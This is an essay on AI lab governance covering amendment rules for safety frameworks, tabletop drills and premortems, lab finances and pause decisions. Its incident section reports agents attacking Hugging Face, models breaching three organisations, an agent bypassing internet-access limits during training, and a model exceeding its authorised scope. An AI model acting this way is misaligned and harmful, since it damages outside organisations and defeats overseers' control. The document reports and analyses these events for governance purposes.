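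The weapons pledge didn't depend on a capability test or forecast, and Google would have struggled to hide a large weapons contract from the staff working on it, so breaking the pledge secretly would have been risky. But Google could remove the pledge without anyone's permission, and did so with a new web page and a blog post. It may have had good reasons to work with democratic governments on defence, but it could have kept the list and added a narrow exception to show readers which weapons work it now considered acceptable.

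### Who can change the rules, and how

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. This means the people the policy restrains also draft its amendments. A lab could let a director or a group of employees propose changes too, since executives have little reason to suggest rules that would restrict them further.

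Anthropic publishes more about its changes than many companies do. It keeps old versions online, gives reasons for each revision and often posts a redline, a copy that marks every addition and deletion. At the end of May 2026, Anthropic listed seven revisions of the original policy, four of them with redlines. The February 2026 rewrite, the largest change, had none, though a redline of a complete rewrite would be nearly unreadable. A table showing whether Anthropic had kept, changed or dropped each old commitment would have been more useful, and it could have included a reason for each one dropped.

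Readers can't always rely solely on Anthropic's description of a policy change. In April 2026, the company said on its website that neither of two updates significantly changed the substance of the policy. In the policy's changelog, it acknowledged that the new definition of the research threshold involved "some substantive changes". The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the first would have had little reason to open the document.

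Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its safety framework on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object. California's SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days after a material change to its legally required framework to publish the new text and a justification. Signatories of the EU's code of practice must record how and why they changed their frameworks and send updates to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Both the law and the code require companies to document their reasons for a change, but allow them to make the change first.

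American federal agencies usually have to publish a new rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. The law exempts rules that relieve a restriction, because the delay mainly protects the people who have to comply. When an AI lab removes a restriction, the public bears much of the risk, so the exemption should instead cover changes that add restrictions. A lab could tighten a rule immediately but have to wait, say, 90 days before loosening one. If a rule was blocking an urgent security fix, the board could suspend it for two weeks, after which it would automatically apply again.

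Nuclear power plants already follow a rule of this kind. An American operator must get the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval before changing its emergency plan, unless it can show that the change doesn't reduce the plan's effectiveness. Anthropic has only a weak equivalent. When it departs from safeguards described in a Risk Report, it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. This applies to the company's practices, not to the policy itself, which it can amend by the same procedure whether it is tightening or loosening the terms.

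| Amendment rule | In force by December 2026 | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal and approval | At Anthropic, the chief executive and RSO propose, and the board approves after consulting the trust | A veto for the trust over loosening, and a right for others to propose changes |
| Record of changes | Anthropic's changelog and some redlines, and the record required by the EU code | A list of what happened to every old commitment |
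| Stated reasons | Anthropic's practice, and a duty under SB 53 and the EU code for the frameworks they cover | Separate reasons for each loss of protection |
| Notice | Publication by the effective date at Anthropic, and within 30 days of a change under SB 53 | A waiting period before loosening |
| Stricter rules for loosening | None apparent in the leading labs' frameworks | Longer notice and outside approval |

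Someone has to decide which changes count as loosening, and a workable test is whether the new text permits anything the old text forbade. Anthropic's rewrite would count because it removed the general duty to pause, even though it also added Risk Reports. The board could vote separately on the parts that loosen the rules, so that it could approve a welcome addition without also approving an unwelcome deletion.

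The July 2026 change to the research threshold is a harder case. Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not apply if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. The earlier text could be read as covering that situation. The revision took effect a week before the date by which METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months later, which suggests that it wasn't changing the definition to avoid meeting it. If an outside body had approved the change in July, readers would not have had to guess at Anthropic's motives.

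Stricter amendment rules can also backfire. Suppose a lab would gain 18 from escaping a rule. Under the stricter rules it would lose 20 by amending, while the expected penalty for a secret breach is 15. Amending would leave the lab 2 worse off, but a secret breach would leave it 3 better off on average. A board that makes open changes harder therefore has to improve detection at the same time, or the lab may replace honest amendments with hidden violations. The lab might also respond by promising less to begin with.

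A law avoids part of this problem because a company can't amend it by itself. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. To escape that rule, a lab would have to persuade legislators, and it would have less to gain from escaping because its competitors would be waiting too.

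## Rehearsing hard decisions

A lab can leave a safety rule unchanged for years and still fail to follow it when it matters. The executives may not know which of them can stop a launch, or may spend two days arguing about whether the rule applies. They can discover these problems with little effort by practising the decision before they have to make it about a real model. OpenAI and Anthropic both once publicly promised to hold such exercises, but neither company's current safety framework includes that promise.

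### The drills that labs promised

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, OpenAI said its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would call for safety drills, and recommended at least one a year. OpenAI hoped that working out sensible default responses in advance would give staff "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies. It also wanted to learn how to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture", a candid acknowledgment that the company's own ambitions might be what goes wrong.

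OpenAI (2023) assigned its preparedness team to manage the drills, but the company's leadership had the final say on them, as on other safety decisions. The chief executive could therefore have rejected a drill designed to test how he handled commercial pressure.

OpenAI also included a worked example that could almost have served as a rehearsal script. In it, the preparedness team discovers a better prompting technique and forecasts that a model will reach the Critical level for cybersecurity within six months. The SAG accepts the evidence, the chief executive agrees, the board does not overrule him, and an outside audit confirms that the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI faced a similar situation with Astra in 2026. In the example, though, everyone agrees at every step and nobody has promised the model to a customer, so it explains the procedure but doesn't test it under pressure.

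In April 2025, OpenAI listed "Deprioritize safety drills" among the changes in the second version of the framework. It said it was moving to "a more durable approach" of continuously red-teaming its safeguards and assessing how well they worked. It kept the fast-track procedure for urgent risks but no longer promised to practise it. In the same version, OpenAI said that safeguarding stronger models would take a new level of planning and coordination across the company, which seems to be a reason to hold more drills.

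Anthropic made a more specific promise in its May 2025 policy. It said it would run exercises to make sure it was ready for incidents, and named three scenarios: pausing training because a model had reached a capability threshold, responding to a security incident involving model weights, and dealing with a severe jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). It also promised to prepare staff for possible pauses. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it left the exercises out of its governance commitments. It had not restored them by July, and did not list their removal in its changelog.

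The rewrite may explain the loss of the first scenario, because Anthropic dropped its general duty to pause and no longer had a fixed pause to rehearse. However, a pause that depends on executives' judgement is harder to carry out than one required by a rule, so executives arguably need more practice at it. The rewrite did not make stolen weights or severe jailbreaks less likely.

None of this proves that either company stopped holding exercises. OpenAI says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires, and these could include drills. Anthropic still promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, which could also include exercises. Neither company appears to have published the results of an exercise, so there is also no public proof that any took place while the promises were in force. A reviewer inside either lab could settle the question quickly by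 asking for the date of the last exercise, the attendance list and the problems participants agreed to fix.

Both companies have also written incident plans for regulators. Part of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes how the company would respond to a safety incident, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). These plans are useful, but a plan can look complete until someone tries to follow it and finds, for example, that a person it names has left the company.

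### Whether red-teaming can replace drills

OpenAI's reason for the change has some merit. Red-teaming goes on all year and finds real flaws, while a yearly drill takes an afternoon of executives' time and may only make them feel prepared. If a lab could do only one of the two, it should choose red-teaming. The method is also improving quickly, and Anthropic marked its own red-teaming goal as completed nearly three months early.

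But red-teaming tests how a model behaves, and the lab also needs to know how its executives will respond to the findings. Ten days after OpenAI deprioritised drills, it released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. More testing might have produced more warnings, but the same people would have weighed them against the same encouraging numbers. A drill could have shown them beforehand that they hadn't agreed how to handle testers' concerns that the formal tests didn't confirm.

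A lab can combine the two methods. The red team could, with one director's approval, send an invented but realistic finding through its usual reporting channel and measure how long it takes to reach someone who can stop a launch. If the finding takes three days and the lab usually makes its release decisions two days after the final tests, a real warning would arrive too late. The director should end the test before anyone halts real work or calls a customer, and should tell staff afterwards why the lab ran it, because otherwise they may treat the next real warning as another test.

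### How to run a tabletop exercise

The usual way to rehearse a decision is a tabletop exercise, in which decision-makers discuss an invented crisis in their real roles. It takes about three hours. The chief executive has to attend in person, because a deputy can only guess what the chief executive would do. The heads of safety, product, finance, security and legal should also attend, as should at least one board member, since the board may later have to judge the decision.

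A facilitator runs the exercise, and a colleague plays everyone outside the room, such as customers, journalists and regulators. The facilitator releases information in stages, because real news arrives in pieces and the first pieces are often wrong. Participants must make a decision within a time limit at the end of each stage. Without a limit, they can say "we'd look into it" instead of deciding. Participants should do as much of the real work as they can, such as writing the message to the customer or finding the phone number of the engineer who can shut down a training run at night.

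An observer who takes no part in the discussion keeps a log. She records who made each decision and when, which rule they relied on, and what information they wanted but couldn't get. She doesn't grade the decisions, because participants who expect a grade will perform for her.

Afterwards the group spends at least half an hour reviewing the log. For each problem, one person agrees to fix it by a certain date. American emergency agencies follow a similar method under the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program, in which organisers write up the fixes as an improvement plan. Once the fixes are due, the lab repeats the exercise with a different scenario so that nobody can reuse the old answers. Leaving one important person out the second time is a good way to find out how much the first exercise depended on her.

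### A dangerous result three days before a launch

In an example exercise, a fictional lab plans to release a model on Thursday at 10:00. Under its safety framework, the head of safety must approve the release. If any test suggests that the model can carry out a serious cyberattack by itself, the lab must delay the release until it has explained the result. The exercise covers three days of events in three hours.

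| Time in the story | What the participants learn | What they have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | An outside tester says the model completed a full attack in 3 of 40 attempts. The lab's own tests had found nothing. | Who needs to know today, and whether launch preparations continue |
| Monday, 17:00 | The lab's evaluators have tried 20 times and can't reproduce the attack. A thorough test would take five days. | Whether the 20 attempts settle the matter |
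| Tuesday, 11:00 | A rival releases a similar model. The lab's largest customer announces a product that depends on Thursday's launch. | Whether either fact changes what the rule requires |
| Tuesday, 16:00 | A journalist has heard about the result. The head of safety is on a plane until Wednesday evening. | Who acts for her, and what to tell the journalist and the customer |
| Wednesday, 12:00 | Nothing new | Whether to launch, delay or launch with restrictions, with reasons in writing |

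The message on Monday afternoon is meant to mislead. If the attack really works in 3 out of 40 attempts, or 7.5% of the time, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is about 21% (0.925²⁰). The evaluators would need 39 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. An executive who wants to save the launch will be tempted to take "we couldn't reproduce it" to mean "it isn't real", and the observer should note whether anyone objects.

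After Tuesday's news about the rival, the group may argue that one more such model adds little risk. That might be a good argument, but it only counts if the lab's rule allows for it, so the facilitator should have someone find the relevant clause and read it aloud. The customer's announcement adds a different kind of pressure, because a delay would now mean a phone call on Thursday morning with a specific customer who has a contract.

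Suppose the participants decide to delay for a week. The observer's log might still show that nobody opened the safety framework for the first 70 minutes, that two people each believed they were acting for the head of safety, and that the finance chief had to guess what the delay would cost. The head of safety then names a deputy in writing, and the finance chief prepares a proper estimate. The lawyer discovers that the customer's contract has no clause for postponing delivery on safety grounds and starts drafting one. A group that had only discussed whether it believed in the rule would not have thought of these fixes.

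In the next exercise, the alarming result should turn out to be a fault in the tester's equipment. If delay is always the right answer, participants will learn to give it automatically. They also need practice at restarting after a delay, which requires someone to say that the evidence is now good enough and take responsibility for that judgment.

A tabletop exercise is much better at showing whether a lab can carry out a hard decision than whether its leaders would make it. The chief executive can stop an imaginary launch without losing any money, and everyone in the room will admire him for it. The facilitator can make the exercise a better test of the leaders by basing it on a real launch a few months away, using the lab's own contracts, and asking the product lead to argue for the launch as hard as she would in real life. If the chief executive won't delay the launch even in an exercise,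 the director in the room has reason to doubt that he would delay a real one.

### Premortems

A tabletop exercise can only test the problems its author thought of. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised a quick way to find others in "Performing a Project Premortem", a 2007 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. The leader tells the team to imagine that its plan has already gone ahead and failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. Then they take turns reading out one new reason each until the lists run out. The team uses the combined list to improve the plan.

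A lab could apply this to its rule for pausing training. The leader might say, "It is next June. We paused in March and restarted after nine days, though the problem that made us pause was still there. What happened?" One person might write that nobody had defined when the problem counted as solved. Another might write that 200 researchers had nothing to do and their managers kept complaining. A third might write that the pause covered only the company's own data centres, so the team moved the work to a supplier's. Each reason points to a gap in the rule, and the lab can add the best ones to its next tabletop script.

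The method also makes it easier to criticise the boss's plan. People who keep quiet for fear of seeming difficult can speak up when asked to explain a failure, because a colleague who offers no reasons now looks unimaginative. It works less well if the chief executive goes first, because the others will infer which reasons are welcome.

### The experiments behind these methods

In the same article, Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. He attributed this to "Back to the Future", a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, and consultants have repeated the figure ever since. The study doesn't support the claim in that form. Its participants explained events that were either certain or merely possible, and either past or future. People who treated an outcome as certain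 gave fuller explanations with more concrete causes, but whether the event was in the past or the future had little effect on its own.

The researchers counted and classified the reasons people gave but did not measure whether those reasons later proved correct. At most, a figure like 30% can describe how many more reasons people produce, and an executive who writes down 13 reasons instead of 10 may have added three bad ones. The study does support one detail of the method, stating that the plan has failed rather than that it might fail.

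Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in "Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence" (2010). They gave 178 people a plan for handling an H1N1 flu outbreak and split them into five groups. One group did a premortem. The other four wrote a general critique, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or did no exercise. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than any of the alternatives.

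Lowering people's confidence in a plan helps only if they were overconfident to begin with, and a premortem on an excellent plan might make them needlessly nervous. The study's participants also had no stake in the flu plan, while executives at a lab may have spent a year on a model and told investors about it. But people with that much invested are more likely to be overconfident, so a premortem that makes them doubt their plan is probably worth half an hour. The study doesn't show whether they would act on the doubt.

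There is much more evidence for if-then plans, in which a person decides in advance what she will do if a certain situation arises. A lab's trigger has the same form. In "Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement" (2006), Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined the results of 94 tests, which had more than 8,000 participants in total. Most of the tests compared people who had only set a goal with people who had also made an if-then plan. The average effect was 0.65 standard deviations. If the results followed a bell curve, the average person with a plan would do better than about 74% of the people without one.

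In 2024, Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer published a much larger meta-analysis of 642 tests. They found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the type of outcome. The plans helped more when people were strongly motivated and when they had a chance to rehearse. The rehearsal result is the closest this research comes to directly supporting drills.

Most of these studies concerned individuals with personal goals, such as exercising or taking their medicine, or tasks in a laboratory. If-then plans mainly help people who want to do something but forget, get distracted or put off starting. A chief executive whose model has failed a test hesitates because stopping would be expensive and several colleagues disagree with him, not because he has forgotten the result, and a plan helps much less with those problems. The findings transfer better to the staff who watch a training run at night,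 such as those at OpenAI who apply its 30-minute rule for security alerts. Someone who has practised pausing a run is less likely to hesitate after the 30 minutes because she is unsure whether she is allowed to pause it.

In "Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups" (2015), Frank Wieber, Lukas Thürmer and Gollwitzer studied groups deciding how much more to invest in a failing project. Groups that had made an if-then plan to look at the project as a neutral observer would were less inclined to keep investing. A lab could make a similar plan for safety results that arrive after it has announced a launch date, with the chair asking what the group would decide if it had announced nothing. But the participants had no careers or shares at stake, so the effect on real executives could be much weaker.

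"Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?" (2013), by Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli, combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 participants and found that discussing an exercise afterward improved performance by about 25% on average compared with control groups. People in such studies usually repeat similar tasks, so they can soon apply what they learned, whereas executives may face one disputed launch a year. This makes a second exercise more valuable than the first because it lets executives apply those lessons, but the second is also easier to cancel.

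### What happened after two large exercises

Researchers have found it much harder to show that exercises improve an organisation's response to a real emergency, because they can't cause a flood to test how a city responds. Many studies of health emergency exercises therefore ask participants how prepared they feel afterwards, and participants tend to feel more prepared. Their confidence may be justified, but executives whom an exercise had made overconfident would give the same answers.

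Two government exercises offer better evidence because each was followed by a real disaster. In July 2004, federal, state and local officials met in Baton Rouge to plan for Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that would flood New Orleans. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded the city. The planners had correctly predicted the flooding, the need for mass rescue and the large number of residents who could not leave without help. But several parts of the plan were still unfinished, and officials had postponed follow-up work because they lacked money.

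In October 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, in which about 950 people responded to an imaginary flu pandemic. The organisers concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic, and made 22 recommendations. Most were still incomplete when COVID-19 arrived.

Both exercises found real weaknesses, so they worked as tests. The failures came afterwards, in the quiet period when the fixes had to compete with other work for money and attention. A board that receives an enthusiastic report on an exercise should ask how many fixes from the previous one are complete. If only 3 out of 15 are, another exercise would mostly find the same problems.

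Lab executives have one advantage over the officials in Louisiana because they control nearly everything they would need to fix. Naming a deputy or rewriting a customer contract also costs almost nothing compared with strengthening a levee. An exercise that produces only paperwork can still be worthwhile if the lack of that paperwork would have delayed the decision.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

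AI labs faced these decisions in practice in the summer and autumn of 2026. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. It made this public the next day.

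On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in incidents dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

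On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities had together made its work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. Besides pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks, it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. It began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

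A wider pause came within three weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped the run, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By 25 September the company had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead linked this pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident additional safeguards were in place.

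On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. In November Anthropic made a similar choice about training when it moved the start of its next model to January.

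These events count against the most cynical view of safety commitments, since both companies stopped valuable work and OpenAI gave up a planned launch. Neither had publicly promised to hold drills. Perhaps they had rehearsed privately, or perhaps executives facing a serious enough incident will act whether or not they have practised. Because the decisions followed break-ins that made headlines around the world, they don't show what either company would have done about an equally worrying test result that never became public.

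### What a rehearsal could have settled

A good exercise might have helped OpenAI find out sooner that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, though OpenAI could not have learned of the attack in advance from an exercise. Four days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were probably responsible. A tabletop exercise could begin with another company announcing a break-in. The facilitator could then ask who checks whether one of the lab's own tests caused it, which records they need, and how quickly they can get them. Many labs would probably find that nobody does this check.

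OpenAI could also have decided in advance what "pause" meant. Its August pause was partial, while its September pause covered far more. Either choice could be right, but the security and research teams should find out before a pause begins if they use the word differently. In an exercise, someone would have to go through current workloads and note which ones stop, which ones safety researchers still need, and who can approve an exception. The group could then save the list as a template and update it every quarter.

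Incident notification is also well suited to rehearsal because much of it is routine. According to Anthropic's summary of SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice have as little as two days to make a first report on the most serious incidents.

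The harder question is often whether an incident must be reported. Most of SB 53's definition requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about, so a lab's lawyers could reasonably disagree about a break-in that hurt nobody. They should have that argument in an exercise before they face it with a deadline running. The lab could decide then that it will always notify the affected organisation within a day, and will tell regulators if its lawyers still disagree after two days. It should have a named contact in every country where it has promised to report incidents or has many users. The exercise should include at least one foreign government, because in 2026 Australia's government was notified late. A colleague could play an Australian official to test whether staff have the right phone number.

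The GPT-6.1 Astra decision would have been harder to settle in advance. A rehearsal could have established who may withdraw a planned release, who tells customers, and how often a model may exceed its authority in tests before the lab holds it back. The executives would still have needed judgement and good tests to decide whether a particular failure was a minor bug or a sign of something worse, but a lab that has practised the administrative parts has more time for both.

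Most exercises end when the executives stop the launch. OpenAI's condition for restarting in September was its own confidence in additional safeguards, which suggests that labs should also practise the later stages. A script could open on the tenth day of a pause. The engineers have finished four of the five safeguards they promised, and the fifth will take another month. A rival has released a better model, two senior researchers have had calls from recruiters, and the head of research says the fifth safeguard was never essential. The participants have 40 minutes to decide whether to restart. The observer should note in particular whether anyone can produce the original list of five safeguards, and who wrote it.

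## Preparing for financial pressure

The people deciding whether to restart after a pause also need to know how much longer the lab can pay its bills. Executives who believe in a safety rule and have practised applying it may still launch early if waiting would mean defaulting on a loan. A lab can work out beforehand how long a delay it could afford and who could cut that delay short.

### Who could withdraw support, and how fast

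| Source of pressure | What the lab could lose | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | The next funding round, or a high share price | A round can collapse in days, but money already invested normally stays |
| Lenders | Unused credit, and the loan itself if the lab breaches its terms | Days to weeks |
| Compute suppliers | Computing capacity | The notice period in the contract, while bills keep arriving every month |
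| Large customers | Revenue | At once if they pay by use, otherwise at renewal |
| Governments as buyers | Contracts, and business from companies that work for the government | Days |
| Staff who hold shares | Their work | Two weeks or less for most American employees |

This pressure can work without anyone making a threat. In 2025 OpenAI was raising $40 billion in a round led by the Japanese group SoftBank, which announced that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI was negotiating safety conditions with two attorneys general while $20 billion depended on restructuring in time.

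A delay that lowers the share price also lowers the wealth of staff, who can act faster than almost anyone else. In 2023 a pending share sale gave OpenAI's employees a strong reason to side with Sam Altman against the board.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI owe

Anthropic had to publish its finances before it listed in November 2026. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives its largest reported loss as a net $104 billion for the nine months to September. That figure is misleading because about $94.3 billion of it was an accounting charge, mostly on convertible notes, which are loans investors can swap for shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

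The business itself came close to breaking even. It made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Financial Express reported a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then a loss of $567 million in the third on revenue of $16.96 billion. The third-quarter figures are unaudited. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the swing to $5 billion of short-term computing power.

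The compute contracts create much more pressure than past losses. By 10 November Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. A week earlier, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments that were not included in Anthropic's total at the time. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, Reuters had found in an earlier draft of the filing that about 80% of a smaller total, $518 billion, was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

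Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its competitors. The amounts below come from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*.

| Supplier | Commitment | Until | Other relationships with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Owns xAI, a competing lab |
| Google | $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Invests in Anthropic, resells Claude and competes with it |
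| Amazon | $110 billion | April 2036 | Invests in Anthropic, resells Claude and competes with it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Resells Claude and competes with it |

Anthropic will owe SpaceX alone about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is more than half of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter. If Anthropic then delayed a model for three months, it would still owe SpaceX, which owns a competitor, more than $9 billion for that period.

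Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise and can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Two customers supplied about 20% of revenue and many large buyers had no long-term contract, according to a Wall Street Journal account of a draft, relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026). Anthropic warned in the prospectus that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements, as summarised in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

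For now, however, Anthropic has plenty of cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its cash at about $131 billion in late October, and the listing brought in roughly $79 billion more. The strain would come later, as suppliers deliver what Anthropic has ordered. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest deals will average $103 billion a year once delivered, while third-quarter revenue was running at about $68 billion a year. Anthropic could survive a quarter without growth, but several flat years would be much harder.

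The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the company's duties as a public benefit corporation. According to NDTV Profit, the company also warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value. These disclosures make a safety delay easier to defend in court, but the company would still have to fund it.

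More worrying, the blogger Mowshowitz (also known as thezvi) reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic intends to automate AI research and will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If he is right, the company's finances depend on automating AI research, which its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) treats as one of its most serious thresholds. A delay at that threshold would then hurt the business more than a delay to almost any other product.

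OpenAI has not filed a public prospectus, so its figures are less certain. In November 2025, Altman put its compute commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending by 2030. Neither figure is audited, and they cover different periods and may count different things.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through a leak. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, gives revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Nearly half of the costs went to Microsoft, a major shareholder. OpenAI still shelved its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, so a lab can delay a release despite heavy losses.

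### What a three-month delay costs

A hypothetical lab has $18 billion in cash. It spends $4 billion a month and earns $3 billion, so it loses $1 billion a month and its cash will last 18 months. A failed safety test then forces it to delay a model for three months. Some customers move to a rival's newer model, and monthly revenue falls to $2 billion. Costs stay at $4 billion because the lab has to pay for its chips whether or not it launches anything.

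| End of month | Cash without a delay ($bn) | Cash with a delay ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 15 | 12 |

If revenue then returns to $3 billion, the remaining $12 billion lasts another 12 months. Runway from the start of the delay is therefore 15 months instead of 18, which most finance chiefs would consider affordable.

But suppose the lab has also borrowed $10 billion on the condition that its cash never falls below $14 billion. The delay brings its cash to exactly $14 billion after two months and below that in the third, although the lab can still pay all its bills. If the lender demanded immediate repayment, the lab would be left with less than $4 billion, enough for about three months. More probably, the lender would waive the breach in return for a fee or a firm launch date. The lender would then have real authority over the release, despite having no formal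 say in the decision.

The loan also leaves executives four months, rather than the original 18, to raise money or renegotiate. Even with no delay, cash would fall to the $14 billion floor after those four months.

The cash a lab needs at the start of a delay is the loan's floor plus the loss it will make in each month of the delay:

cash needed = floor + months of delay × (monthly costs − monthly revenue during the delay)

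In this case the sum is 14 + 3 × (4 − 2) = 20, so the lab is $2 billion short. Its delay reserve, the money it keeps above the floor to pay for a delay, is $4 billion but should be $6 billion.

Even $20 billion is too little, because the lab would end the delay exactly at the floor and fall below it the next day. If it then needs six months to raise money and loses $1 billion a month during that time, it should start with $26 billion. If revenue also stays at $2 billion for the first three of those months, it needs $29 billion. The finance chief should therefore spend more time estimating how quickly customers would return than refining the estimate of the delay's cost.

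These figures are for a delayed release, and a pause in training could have a very different effect. Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute budget in the first half of 2026 on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware, and said that customers wanted more computing power than it could supply. A lab in that position could pause a training run and sell some of the capacity this freed, which might raise its revenue for a few months. Customers would eventually leave if its models fell behind, but a pause wouldn't necessarily lose money from the first day.

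### Reserves, contracts and pay

A lab should keep its delay reserve in a separate account and require a board committee's consent to spend it on anything else. Otherwise, in a quiet year, managers will spend the idle money on something else that seems worthwhile. But reserves are expensive. The invented lab would need another $8 billion to reach the $26 billion level, and a rival could spend the same sum on chips.

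Changing the loan may be cheaper. If the lender agreed to lower the floor to $10 billion for a safety delay, the lab would need $16 billion (10 + 6), which is less than the $18 billion it already has. The lower floor would have to outlast the delay, because the lab would finish with $12 billion and keep losing money, and would be in breach immediately if the original floor returned on launch day.

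Lenders will worry that a lab could call any late product a safety delay. The loan agreement could require the safety officer and a board committee to certify the reason for a delay, and limit the concession to one delay a year. The lender would still charge for the concession, and the lab should compare that charge with the cost of holding another $4 billion.

A supply contract could let the lab postpone some payments during a certified delay, or rent its unused chips to someone else. If the lab could postpone $500 million a month, it would need $1.5 billion less at the start, though it would owe that money later. Customer contracts need a similar clause so that customers can't claim damages if the lab postpones delivery for safety reasons.

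Dependence on one customer makes these estimates less reliable. If a customer who supplied 20% of the invented lab's normal revenue also left during the delay, the lab would lose a further $600 million a month and need $21.8 billion in cash instead of $20 billion. A strict cap on any customer's share of revenue would mean turning away good business. The lab could instead add to its reserve whenever one customer's share passes, say, 10%.

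A lab can refuse some revenue more easily before anyone has offered it. It can list the customers, uses and sources of investment it will turn down, with a reason for each. The list also lets salespeople stop pursuing a deal before their bonuses depend on it. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese control from using Claude. Dario Amodei later said the company had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

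Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) reviews major contracts, and the company gives deployment partnerships as an example. It does not say whether the officer also reviews loans and compute purchases, which can matter more to whether the company can afford a delay. The officer already has a duty to oversee whether the policy has "sufficient resources". That duty would be a good basis for asking, before Anthropic signs a loan or compute contract, whether it could still make the payments if its next model were three months late.

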